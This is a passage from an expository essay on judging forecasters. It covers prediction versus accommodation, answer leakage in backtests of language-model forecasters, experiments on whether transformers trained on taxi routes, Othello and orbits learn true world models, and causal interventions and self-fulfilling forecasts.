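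Anyone who can see both equations can make this correction and doesn't need to know who predicted what. But a reader who knows only that some theory fits 20 points with an error of 0.5 can't tell whether the theory is very good or fits closely because it has ten constants. If the theorist announced the theory before the measurements were made, it can't have been fitted to their noise. Hitchcock and Sober conclude that prediction is better evidence than fitting known data in some cases but not in others, and they take no position on how common each kind of case is.

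The final equation may not be enough, because it doesn't show what the theorist tried and discarded. Deborah Mayo discusses a study that compared many experiences in infancy, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail biting. A researcher who checks 200 such pairs at the 5% significance level should expect about ten to look significant by chance, and a paper that reported only those ten would look convincing.

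Accommodation may also have an advantage. *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation* (Dellsén, 2025) argues that scientists are less likely to have manipulated or invented data that a theory accommodates than data it predicted, presumably because people want the predictions they have announced to come true.

### Taking the outcomes in a different order

Sequential testing guards against fitting noise because no outcome helps to forecast itself. This might seem to require taking the outcomes in the order in which they happened, but for the log score it doesn't. System A, in the two-day example, gave two wet days a probability of 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. Now suppose someone reveals the second day first. A's probability that it was wet is 0.32, and its probability that the first day was wet as well is then 0.18/0.32 = 0.5625. The product is again 0.18, so the total log score is 1.715 in both directions.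 (The total Brier score changes slightly, from 0.650 to 0.654.)

The same is true for any number of outcomes if all the forecasts come from one joint distribution that a designer fixed without using those outcomes. Such a system deserves as much credit for correctly forecasting past weather as for correctly forecasting future weather. This favours Worrall's view over Whewell's, since the outcomes may already have happened as long as the designer did not use them.

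Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, prove that when the order of the data carries no information, the log score is the only one in a broad class of sequential scores whose total never depends on the order. A neural network's total log score usually does depend on the order of its training examples, because its training doesn't follow Bayes's theorem exactly. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes this dependence, and also that shuffling the examples at random leaves the expected total unchanged.

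The result also connects sequential testing with cross-validation. Take the program that gives rain a probability of (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2), and suppose that two of three days are wet. The program gives these outcomes a probability of 1/12 in any order, so its total log score is ln 12 = 2.485. Cross-validation can hide one, two or all three days and forecast them from the rest, averaging over every way of choosing them:

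| Days hidden | Average log score per hidden day |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.924 |
| 2 | 0.868 |
| 3 | 0.693 |

The three averages add up to 2.485. Fong and Holmes prove that this holds for any Bayesian model of this kind and any number of observations. Hiding one observation at a time, a common form of cross-validation, therefore gives only the part of the total in which the model has the most data to learn from.

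The other parts can make the comparison misleading, because they include forecasts based on hardly any data. Fong and Holmes simulated 100 points around a sloping line and compared the correct model with one that assumed no slope. When the correct model initially allowed for an extremely wide range of slopes, its total was 160.8, worse than the other model's 158.8 (lower is better). When they required every forecast to use at least a tenth of the data, and rescaled the totals to match, the correct model did better, with 150.9 against 153.8.

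Cross-validation has a different weakness when neighbouring outcomes are related. Unlike the sequential methods Grünwald describes, it uses later outcomes to predict earlier ones. Suppose each day's temperature is the previous day's plus a random step with a variance of 1. A forecaster who knows only the past has an expected squared error of 1. If the tester hides a single day, the forecaster can also use the temperature on the day after, and the expected squared error falls to 0.5, half of what it will be in use.

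### How backtests of AI forecasters leak

A large language model is a neural network trained on an enormous body of text to predict how text continues. The safest way to test its forecasts is to ask about events that haven't happened yet, but the outcomes may not be known for months or years. Developers therefore often use backtests, in which they choose a past date, ask the model to forecast what happened after it, and grade the answers immediately. A backtest is as good as a real forecast if the model had no access to the outcomes. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* why this is hard to arrange.

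The choice of questions can reveal the answers. For example, a tester in 2025 could use a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100, because her death in 2022 settled it. But nobody could have confirmed a "yes" before 2026, so a forecaster who knows the test is taking place in 2025 can deduce that the answer is "no". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one data set and at least 10% in another had this fault. They recommend using only questions for which the tester could have confirmed every possible answer by the date of the test.

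Questions written afterwards from news reports can give away their answers, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. In one such data set, even weak classifiers got over 80% of the yes-or-no questions right by using shortcuts in them. One question, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand, was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit.

Search engines can also leak later information. Developers often let a model search the web but restrict the results to pages from before the chosen date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested these filters on about 390 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. At least one page contained important later information for 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo. At least one page gave the answer outright for 41% on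 Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. For example, a database of missile tests first published in 2017 included launches up to 2023. An old article could have a sidebar with new headlines. An omission could also be informative, as when a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war.

El Lahib and colleagues then gave a language model different sets of pages for 93 questions whose answers had leaked. Its Brier score was 0.242 with clean pages, about the same as with no pages and barely better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. With only the pages that contained the answer or important later information, its score was 0.108. The average effect over all questions would be smaller, because these were chosen for their leaked answers. The same model was also used to label which pages leaked, though its labels matched those of human judges on 76% of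 a sample.

Removing pages that reveal the outcome may not be enough. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results restricted to before December 2018, and pages about the Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently. Those pages may contain no information from after the cutoff, but their ranking reflects the pandemic. A filter can also leak the outcome. According to *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), a system called Agentic Time Machine screens web pages with a filter that uses both the question and its known answer, so the outcome can affect which pages the forecaster sees.

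### Answers in the training text

The answer may also have been in the model's training data. Telling the model to ignore it doesn't solve this. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested nine models on 477 questions and concluded that a model told to forget an outcome does not behave like one that was never trained on it. Testers can instead ask only about events after the model's training cutoff, when its training text is supposed to end. But Paleka and colleagues warn that developers publish these dates as guidance for users, not as guarantees, and that only the model's release date is a strict limit.

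Researchers usually check for this kind of leak by testing whether a model does better on events before its training cutoff than on events after it. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, applied a version of this check to five leading models, using only questions that resolved after the models' cutoffs. None of the models could have memorised the answers, yet four did significantly better on the earlier questions, by up to 0.061 on the Brier score. This is probably because a model's training data is legitimately more useful for predicting the months just after its cutoff than later ones.

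Zhang and Stadie prove that testing a model on more questions about events before its training cutoff can't separate forecasting skill from leaked knowledge of the outcomes. If the model's Brier score on those questions is 0.15, its score without leakage might also be 0.15, or it might be 0.20, with leakage accounting for the 0.05 improvement. The forecasts and outcomes would be the same in both cases.

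Even a vague memory of the outcome can improve a model's score a lot. Suppose a model without that memory would have given an event a 40% chance, and the event happened. Its Brier penalty would have been 0.36. If a faint memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the penalty falls by three quarters, to 0.09. Leaks therefore help most on surprising outcomes, where the penalty would otherwise be largest, and those outcomes best distinguish good forecasters from bad ones.

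Zhang and Stadie measured the effect directly by training two copies of a model on the same documents, except that only one copy's documents stated the outcomes of the questions. With one document per question, that copy's Brier score was about 0.01 better than the other's, and with 64 it was 0.063 better. The gain with 64 documents was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth.

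A tester who can't train a twin can look for a sudden drop in performance exactly at the cutoff, since performance should decline gradually if no answers leaked, or compare the model with one that can't have seen the answers. Zhang and Stadie used such methods and found a drop of 0.078 at the December 2025 cutoff of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, relative to forecasts that two related models had made before the events. The drop was only 0.034 and not statistically significant relative to models from other companies, so the evidence of a leak is suggestive but not strong. They found no significant leak in five other models, but their tests could easily have missed effects smaller than about 0.05.

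### Measuring what the timing is worth

It is fairly clear that, in principle, a computer program's forecast doesn't have to come before the outcome to be good evidence about the program. Suppose someone runs a program on Monday and saves its forecast for Tuesday. On Wednesday she runs an exact copy with the same inputs and the same random numbers. The two forecasts are identical, so the second can't be worse evidence about the program merely because it came later. Making the forecast before the outcome is still useful because it proves that the outcome was not among the inputs, which is very hard to prove in any other way.

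Some developers try to control the inputs instead. *FutureSim* (2026) cuts its forecasters off from the web and gives them a fixed archive of 7.36 million news articles, where they can read only what was published up to the simulated date. This stops them from searching for the answer, but it also withholds most of what a real forecaster could look up, and the events must still be later than the model's training text. Other developers wait for the outcomes. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) reports on forecasts submitted to a live contest, with results about two weeks later. In another live comparison, it excluded every forecast that a program finished after the deadline, because the program could have searched for the answer.

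A tester could measure much of the remaining problem by using both live forecasts and a backtest on the same model. She would collect the model's forecasts before the events, keep the model unchanged, and later backtest it on the same questions with date-restricted search. Since the model can't have learned anything in between, any improvement must come from the search results, apart from chance. She could also score the original forecasts separately on the questions that a backtest would have selected, to see how much the selection inflates the model's score. Neither comparison would detect answers in the training text of a model released after the events. Detecting those requires a twin or some other model that never saw them.

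## Whether accurate forecasters learn the true rules: experiments in worlds whose rules are known

We can't tell from a forecasting record alone, even one with no leaked answers, whether the forecaster has learned the rules that produced the outcomes. Nobody can check this fully for the weather, because nobody knows all of its rules. Researchers therefore train neural networks on street maps, board games and simulated planets, where they know the rules and can examine a network's forecasts separately from its model of the world. Most of these networks are transformers, the design behind large language models. A transformer reads a sequence of symbols, called tokens, and assigns a probability to each possible next token.

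### Taxi routes through Manhattan

In 2024 Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route had a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "N" or "SW". One transformer learned from shortest routes, another from the shortest routes under varying traffic, and a third from random walks. All three nearly always chose a turn that existed. The one trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time between pairs of points that were not in its training data.

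The network did worse on the researchers' two tests of longer sequences, called compression and distinction. The compression test used pairs of routes that reached the same intersection and had the same destination. The researchers drew 30 continuations that the network's probabilities allowed after one route, and the network passed only if it gave every turn in them a probability above 1% after the other. The distinction test compared which sequences of turns were legal in two different situations. Recall is the share of the real differences that the network's probabilities reflect, and precision is the share of the network's differences that are real. In a separate test, the researchers imitated detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with a random legal one.

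| Trained on | Valid next turns | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes when 10% of turns are detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Shortest routes in traffic | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The random-walk network coped much better with detours, but only 51% of its routes were valid when the researchers forced it to take the legal turn it ranked lowest three quarters of the time. They also drew the map that its routes implied, adding a street whenever a route used one that didn't exist. This map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. When they put random errors into correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

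Some of the low scores don't necessarily mean that a network learned the wrong rules. A perfect forecaster of shortest routes would give almost no probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination, and the distinction test would count that as treating the turn as illegal. The compression test is also very strict. If each continuation had an independent 2.3% chance of failing, half of all pairs would fail, as they did for the random-walk network.

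The impossible map is harder to explain away. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a mostly correct map inside the random-walk network. They identified a pattern of internal activity for each intersection. For 99.6% of intersections, the pattern indicated with at least 90% accuracy whether the taxi was there. To test for streets, they inserted the pattern for one intersection, fed in a turn, and measured which intersection's pattern grew most. For 77% of the streets, it was the correct next intersection. They also changed the network's internal representation of the taxi's location to an intersection next to its destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, the network's next turn then reached the destination in at least one trial.

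According to Beckmann and colleagues, the network makes impossible turns because it loses track of which intersection it is at. It represents more than 4,500 intersections with 1,600 numbers, so their patterns overlap. The signal for the current intersection becomes much weaker late in a ride if the destination is still far away. Another intersection's pattern can then become the stronger one, and the network outputs a turn that is legal at that other intersection. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the rides generated to reproduce the map test. When the researchers strengthened the correct signal, illegal turns became much less likely.

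They also found that a pair of routes can fail the compression test even when the network's internal activity gives the correct shared intersection after both routes. Of 146 such pairs they examined, 94 failed. Moving the destination farther away, with the routes unchanged, lowered the compression score from 0.98 to 0.17.

A network with an accurate map could also predict impossible turns if it lost track of its location. This is Duhem's problem again, since the failed forecasts showed that something was wrong but not that it was the map. They were still failures, and an accurate map is of little use for giving directions if the network loses track of its location. The finding applies to the random-walk network and doesn't show that the networks trained on shortest routes have good maps. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports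 that a network trained on shortest routes gets a better compression score if it has to predict several turns ahead instead of one.

### Othello boards

In the board game Othello, a player may place a disc only where it traps a line of the opponent's discs, so the legal moves depend on where the discs already are. In 2023 Li and colleagues trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), a version trained on random legal games predicted legal moves more than 99% of the time.

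Li and colleagues then trained probes, which are formulas or small networks that read a fact about the environment from the numbers inside another network. The probes recovered the whole board. When the researchers edited this internal board, for example by flipping a disc, Othello-GPT predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that the original probes were so complex that they might have computed the board themselves. Later researchers found that they could also read and edit the board with simple linear formulas, provided they labeled discs "mine" or "yours" rather than black or white.

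How much of the board a network learns depends on the games it is trained on. Vafa and colleagues tested two versions of Othello-GPT, one trained on championship games and one on randomly generated games. The championship version scored 0.00 on compression, compared with 0.98 for the random-game version. When they replaced 10% of each network's moves with random legal ones, 5% of the championship version's games remained valid, compared with 97% for the random-game version. Championship players avoid most legal moves, so their games contain little evidence about what would happen after a bad move.

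Vafa and colleagues (2025) examined how a network learns a new task, using a method they call an inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some ways of generalising from limited data over others. For Othello, they gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the network further on 100 labelled sequences of moves. They then checked which labels it predicted for other sequences, and repeated the process with 100 sets of labels. If the network organises games by their boards, it should predict the same label for two sequences that lead to the same board, and often predict different labels for sequences that lead to different boards.

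On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for separating different ones. A transformer with no Othello training before this test scored 0.71 and 0.84. The first network had still learned something useful about the board. When the researchers trained both networks to predict which colour had more discs, the first was right 96% of the time and the second 75%.

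It also had more trouble telling apart boards with the same legal moves than boards with different ones. When the researchers trained networks to output the whole board, the boards they produced were often wrong but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true board. The networks apparently kept enough of the board to list the next moves and represented the rest less accurately.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) explains why such a network learns anything about squares that don't affect the next move. Information about those squares can help with later predictions, which draw on the network's earlier calculations. The network also uses the same parameters throughout the game, so a calculation it learns for one move also runs at other moves. But learning to predict the next move doesn't directly train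 the network to represent these squares, and it represents them less accurately. This fits the second view, on which a system learns as much about its environment as its predictions require.

Average accuracy can also hide mistakes that an opponent could exploit. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) reports a test of 24 networks trained on records of a board game. Programs played against them from 1,000 openings and tried to provoke illegal moves. Against most of the networks, at least one program succeeded nearly every time.

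### Planetary orbits

The same 2025 paper describes a transformer with 109 million parameters, trained on 10 million simulated sequences (about 20 billion tokens) to forecast planets' positions. Its R-squared, the share of the variation in positions that its forecasts accounted for, was above 0.9999. For forecasts one step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of simply repeating the last position.

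Vafa and colleagues then trained this network to output the force on each planet. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the planet's and the sun's masses, divided by the square of the distance between them. For each of five samples of solar systems, the researchers searched for the formula that best described the network's outputs. The five formulas all differed, and none resembled Newton's. One was the cosine of a cosine of one of the masses, and didn't depend on distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law from every sample.

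That comparison is not entirely fair, because a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so nobody could work out the force from the positions alone. The researchers partly allowed for this by including two known forces from each test system in the training data. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the masses can in principle be worked out from the orbits. The resulting formula was still wrong, because in it the force fell exponentially with distance.

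So the network could forecast orbits almost perfectly but could not easily learn Newton's law from examples. This is good evidence that it had not organised its knowledge around forces, but weaker evidence about what information it contained, because its answers also depend on how the extra training changed it.

### Kepler's ellipses or Newton's forces

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to how the network received the positions. The original design rounded each coordinate to one of 7,000 values and treated each value as a separate symbol, so the network had to learn from data that the 3,000th value is next to the 3,001st. A linear formula could recover the coordinates from the network's internal representation of these symbols with an R-squared of only 0.86. Coordinates this imprecise are a poor basis for calculating distances, and especially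 the inverse squares of distances.

Liu and colleagues instead supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers. With this change, small errors accumulated when the network forecast many steps ahead from its own forecasts, and the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the forecasts much more stable.

They also varied the window, meaning the number of past positions the network could use. In Newton's mechanics, two successive positions are enough to calculate the next one. Kepler's method is to fit an ellipse to the whole path and continue it. They used linear probes to see how well each network represented the quantities that each method needs:

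| Window | R-squared for the force | R-squared for the ellipse's size, shape and orientation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The choice of window therefore seems to determine whether the network uses Newton's method or Kepler's. The evidence is limited because every orbit had the same central mass, so the force per unit of the planet's mass depended only on the planet's position. In the earlier experiment, the suns ranged from half to five times the mass of ours. The evidence is also limited because an R-squared of 0.9 means that each network contains a rough version of the other's quantities.

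The network with the long window made better forecasts, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two points. Choosing the window by forecast error alone would therefore have favoured the network that uses Kepler's ellipses and doesn't calculate forces accurately. Liu and colleagues chose a window of two because they already knew the form of Newton's law.

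Newton's law makes a single planet move in an ellipse, so if both methods worked perfectly, their forecasts for undisturbed orbits would be identical. Telling them apart requires a case where their forecasts differ. Suppose a planet follows a circle of radius 1, and a sudden push raises its speed by 10%. In the units of this experiment, Newton's law puts it at a distance of 1.53 about 22 steps later. A forecaster who fits an ellipse to the last 100 positions will at first predict a distance close to 1, because nearly all of those positions come from the old orbit. A network that uses only the last two positions should forecast well as soon as both come from after the push, because the new orbit is well within the range of the training data. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that has learned the mechanism will do better in unfamiliar conditions.

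### Networks that track hidden states

Other experiments give more support to the idea that good prediction produces an accurate model. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) generated sequences from small machines with hidden states. An ideal observer who knows how the machine works can't see which state it is in, but can assign a probability to each state and update these probabilities by Bayes's theorem after every symbol. For a machine with three states, all the sets of probabilities the observer could reach form a fractal when plotted.

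The researchers trained a transformer to predict the next symbol, then tried to recover these probabilities from 64 numbers inside it using a linear formula. The formula reproduced the fractal, even when they fitted it to a fifth of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the data so that the probabilities no longer matched the sequences, the fractal disappeared.

Their second machine shows that the network can learn more than it needs for the next prediction. The machine produces two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and then starts again. Someone who knows where the cycle starts gives the second bit a probability of one half whatever the first bit was, but needs the first bit to predict the third. The researchers compared distances between the network's internal states with distances between the ideal observer's probabilities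 for the hidden states and got an R-squared of 0.95, versus 0.31 for distances between next-symbol forecasts. The theory of causal states predicts this result, because it separates histories whenever any later prediction differs.

Two follow-up studies tested environments made of several parts. In one, *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined the outputs of five independent processes into single symbols, so nothing in the data labelled the parts. Tracking every combination of the processes' states would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes 10. The network settled on about 10. When the processes were not fully separable, the network still treated them as separate at first, so its internal model was simpler than the environment and its forecasts were less accurate. It added dimensions only later.

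*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) used a forecasting network and two simulated agents that respond to each other. A linear formula applied to the network's internal activity recovered an ideal observer's probabilities for each agent's hidden state with an R-squared of at least 0.992. The researchers then replaced the network's internal probabilities for one agent with those from a different history. Its forecasts moved about 98% of the way to what Bayes's theorem implies for the altered probabilities, so the network was using them. The method didn't work for every process they tried.

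These results are strong evidence that next-symbol training teaches more than superficial associations, but they can't show which of two equivalent machines produced the data. For example, the machine with float and reset buttons might have two hidden positions or might just toss a coin. A network that predicts its output perfectly could contain a single number that is 1 after a reset and 0 after a float. Researchers choose which hidden states to probe for, so one probe could convert that number into the probability that the machine is on the right, and another could convert it equally well into the state of the coin-tossing machine.

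### Surprise at impossible events

Psychologists test what infants know about objects by showing them impossible events and measuring how long they look. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, adapted this method for V-JEPA, a network that learns by predicting its own internal summary of hidden parts of videos instead of their pixels. The researchers showed it pairs of videos that were the same except that something impossible happened in one, such as a ball rolling behind a screen and never reappearing. They counted a pair as correct if the prediction error was higher for the impossible video, so guessing would give 50%.

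V-JEPA got 98% of pairs right on the IntPhys videos, and 66% and 62% on two other sets of videos. A network that predicted pixels and two language models that could process video did only slightly better than untrained networks. Garrido and colleagues concluded that prediction in a learned representation is enough to produce an understanding of intuitive physics.

Later tests make this conclusion look too strong. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) used more realistic videos, some with moving cameras. V-JEPA's score fell to 54%, and its successor V-JEPA 2 reached 58%, while people got 96%. V-JEPA may have learned regularities that hold only in simple scenes, or it may be unable to apply the right ones in complicated scenes, and the scores don't distinguish these explanations.

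Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, tested whether V-JEPA 2's prediction error measures physical impossibility. They simulated a ball falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. The ball then either stopped at the level of the platform or kept falling. Stopping is normal on the platform and impossible over the opening, and the reverse is true of falling further. The model's average error was higher for stopping in both cases, so with the platform, the normal event produced a higher error than the impossible one. An error threshold set on separate videos had an average accuracy of 53.9% across possible and impossible clips, and flagged about 69% of the possible clips as impossible.

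The error also rises after changes that break no physical law. *LeWorldModel* (2026) reports that, in three simulated environments, a network's error rose when objects suddenly jumped to another place. Hristov and colleagues tested the same kind of network and found that changes of colour raised the error too.

An event is surprising when the prediction error is higher than the forecaster expected, so a high error alone does not show surprise. V-JEPA gives a single prediction without a probability distribution, so it has no expected error, and its prediction error can't distinguish an impossible event from one that is merely hard to predict.

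The error may also come from the wrong part of the video. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) marked where and when each violation became visible and measured the error only there. For a V-JEPA network early in its training, this changed the result for 43 of 150 pairs. In 19 of those, the usual method gave the right answer, but the error at the violation gave the wrong one. By the end of training, the two methods agreed on about 89% of pairs.

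### An experiment that could separate the views

An experiment could measure how much a forecasting record reveals about a model, and what it misses. Researchers would train many networks on the same undisturbed orbits, varying the window and how they supply the coordinates, until the networks' forecast errors were about equal. Analysts would then predict how accurately each network would forecast after a push or when a second heavy body passes. One group of analysts would see only the networks' past forecasts and the outcomes. A second group could also request forecasts of invented orbits, and a third could do that and inspect the networks' internal workings.

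If the analysts with only the record predicted the failures as well as anyone, there would be little practical reason to look beyond issued forecasts. If asking for extra forecasts helped and looking inside added nothing, the second view would gain support. If the analysts who could look inside did best, internal structure would be useful evidence about untested situations. The taxi study suggests these analysts might do best, since someone who knows when the location signal weakens can tell where to expect illegal turns. But Beckmann and colleagues knew about the failures before they looked for the cause, and predicting failures in advance would be a harder test.

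## What changes when the system acts or its forecasts affect the outcome

A record of undisturbed orbits may not show whether a network can predict the result of an intervention, such as pushing a planet off its orbit. A system causes such changes itself when it acts or when people act on its forecasts.

### Seeing a lamp on and switching it on

Suppose a box has two lamps, X and Y. Each is on half the time, and they match 90% of the time. A coin toss inside the box might decide X, with Y copying X nine times out of ten, or it might decide Y, with X copying Y just as often. Either way, both lamps are on 45% of the time and both are off 45% of the time, so someone who sees that X is on should give Y a probability of 0.45/0.5 = 0.9 of being on.

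Now suppose she disconnects X from whatever controls it and switches it on herself. If Y copies X, the probability that Y is on is still 0.9. If X copies Y, her action has no effect on Y, and the probability is 0.5.

Watching the lamps can never tell the two boxes apart, because both boxes give every sequence of observations the same probability, but intervening can do so quickly. Suppose X copies Y. Each time someone switches X on, a forecaster who says 0.9 for Y has an expected log score of 1.204, and one who says 0.5 has 0.693. After ten such trials, the likelihood ratio is typically about 165 to 1 in favour of the forecaster who says 0.5.

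The example of the town with the barometer uses the same numbers as the lamp example. Forecaster B's rain forecasts are the best anyone could make from the barometer, but they don't show what would happen if someone pushed the needle down by hand. The chance of rain would then be 0.5, because the needle and the rain both depend on the air pressure, and pushing the needle doesn't change the pressure.

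A perfect forecaster may have the causes backwards, which seems to support the third view. A defender of the second view can reply that "Y will probably be on if I switch X on" is also a prediction, and anyone can score it by switching X on. Dawid's decision-theoretic account of causation supports this reply. On that account, as in the aspirin example, X affects Y if Y's probabilities differ between switching X on and switching it off. Predictive state representations also include predictions about what will happen if an action is taken.

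The reply seems right, provided that somebody takes the actions and doesn't choose them based on other things that affect the outcome. If a person switches X on only after seeing that Y is on, the lamps will agree every time, even in a box where neither lamp affects the other.

### Working out a model from an agent's choices

An agent can also show what it has learned about its actions by succeeding at goals, without stating forecasts. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) proves that an agent that succeeds at a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that a tester can recover this model from the agent's choices.

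The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and at least two actions. The probability of moving from one state to another after a given action never changes, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of things to achieve, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of steps in the longest sequence. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − *δ*) times the best possible chance. The agent must also be deterministic, meaning it always makes the same choice given the same goal and history.

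Suppose a tester wants to know how often a robot's forward step succeeds on a slippery floor, and the true figure is 70%. She offers the robot a choice of two bets on ten attempts. It wins the first bet if at most *r* steps succeed, and the second if more than *r* do. The robot must show its choice by its first action, such as turning left or right. If *r* is 6, the chance of winning is 35% with the first bet and 65% with the second, so a good robot takes the second. If *r* is 7, the chances are 62% and 38%, so it takes the first.

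The tester asks about every *r* from 0 to 10 and notes where the robot switches bets. A switch at 7 means the success rate is between about 0.65 and 0.74. More attempts would narrow the range. An imperfect robot may switch at the wrong place, but only where the two bets are nearly equally likely to win. If *δ* is 0.1, the robot can't choose a bet whose chance of winning is less than 90% of the other's, so it must still switch at 7 in this example.

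If *P* is the true transition probability, the theorem says that the tester's estimate will be wrong by at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

With *P* = 0.7 and *δ* = 0.1, this is 0.07 for goals of depth 100 and 0.02 for depth 1,000.

The theorem does not apply to agents that look only one step ahead. To reach the door on its next step, a robot only needs to know which action is most likely to get it there. Given two actions, it will choose the same one whether their chances of success are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.6 and 0.5. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the transition probabilities, even partially, from such an agent's choices.

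They also tested the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The recovered probabilities still had a low average error, which fell as the agents became able to achieve deeper goals.

### Objections to the theorem

*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu et al., 2026) argues that the theorem assumes too much of an agent. It proves that no *δ* below 1 can hold for goals of every depth if the agent is less than optimal and chooses using only the current state and the goal, because small disadvantages compound. An agent whose choice at each step is 99% as good as the best one has only 37% of the best possible chance of success after 100 steps, and less than 1% after 500. This result limits how accurate a model the theorem can guarantee for any real agent, but the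 theorem still holds because it covers only goals up to a fixed depth.

Lu and colleagues instead certify an agent's model one transition at a time, using goals whose best possible chance of success depends only on that transition. This allows for an agent that has an accurate model of the steps that matter to its work and a bad model elsewhere. With *P* = 0.7 and *δ* = 0.1, their error bound is 0.032 at depth 100, less than half the original bound. At depth 1,000 it is 0.027, slightly larger than the original, because part of their bound doesn't shrink as the goals get deeper. Their procedure also takes the true transition probability as an input and checks whether the agent's choices are consistent with it, so a tester can use it only for transitions whose probabilities she already knows.

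The original theorem has a similar difficulty. A tester who knows nothing about the floor can ask a robot which bet it would take. But to show that the robot meets the standard of competence, she has to compare its success with the best possible, which depends on the probabilities she is trying to find.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to environments that they can see only in part. A random agent must have a *δ* below one half. The robot's bets show why some limit of this kind is necessary. A robot that chose between them by tossing a coin would win half the time for every *r*. That is always at least half the best possible chance, yet its choices would contain no information about the floor. Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. They combine only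 two sequences of success and failure, whereas "at most 7 successes in ten attempts" covers 968.

The word "model" is also open to objection. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem shows a model is encoded in the agent's choices, not that the agent uses it to plan. A later version of their paper replaced "need" in the title with "contain", which is closer to what they prove. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem, but the tester reading it would have to compute the probabilities from those actions. So the theorem supports the claim that the model is accurate about actions nobody has taken, but not that the agent's workings match the world's.

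The recovered model also doesn't always show what causes what. If the agent can see both lamps but can't switch either on directly, it can plan well by knowing the probability of each combination of lamp states after each of its actions. Those probabilities don't show which lamp copies the other. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent needs a causal model if it must adapt to a large enough set of changes in the environment itself.

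In *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, Freeman, Ha and Metz (2019) let an agent see its environment only at randomly chosen steps. At the other steps, a network inside the agent supplied a substitute observation. Training rewarded success at the task, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and never rewarded correct predictions. The network still learned to fill the gaps well enough to help the agent. A useful model can therefore develop without any training on prediction, but it has to be accurate only where mistakes would hurt the agent's performance. The agents studied by Richens and colleagues must succeed at so many goals that mistakes about nearly any transition would hurt their performance.

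### When a forecast changes the chance of the event

A public forecast can affect the event it predicts. Suppose a newspaper publishes a probability *p* that a bank will suffer a run, and worried readers then withdraw money, so the actual chance of a run becomes 0.1 + 0.8*p*. A forecast is self-consistent if it equals the chance that results from publishing it. The only such forecast here is 0.5, the solution of *p* = 0.1 + 0.8*p*.

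| Published forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Squared gap between them | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.0025 | 0.2125 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

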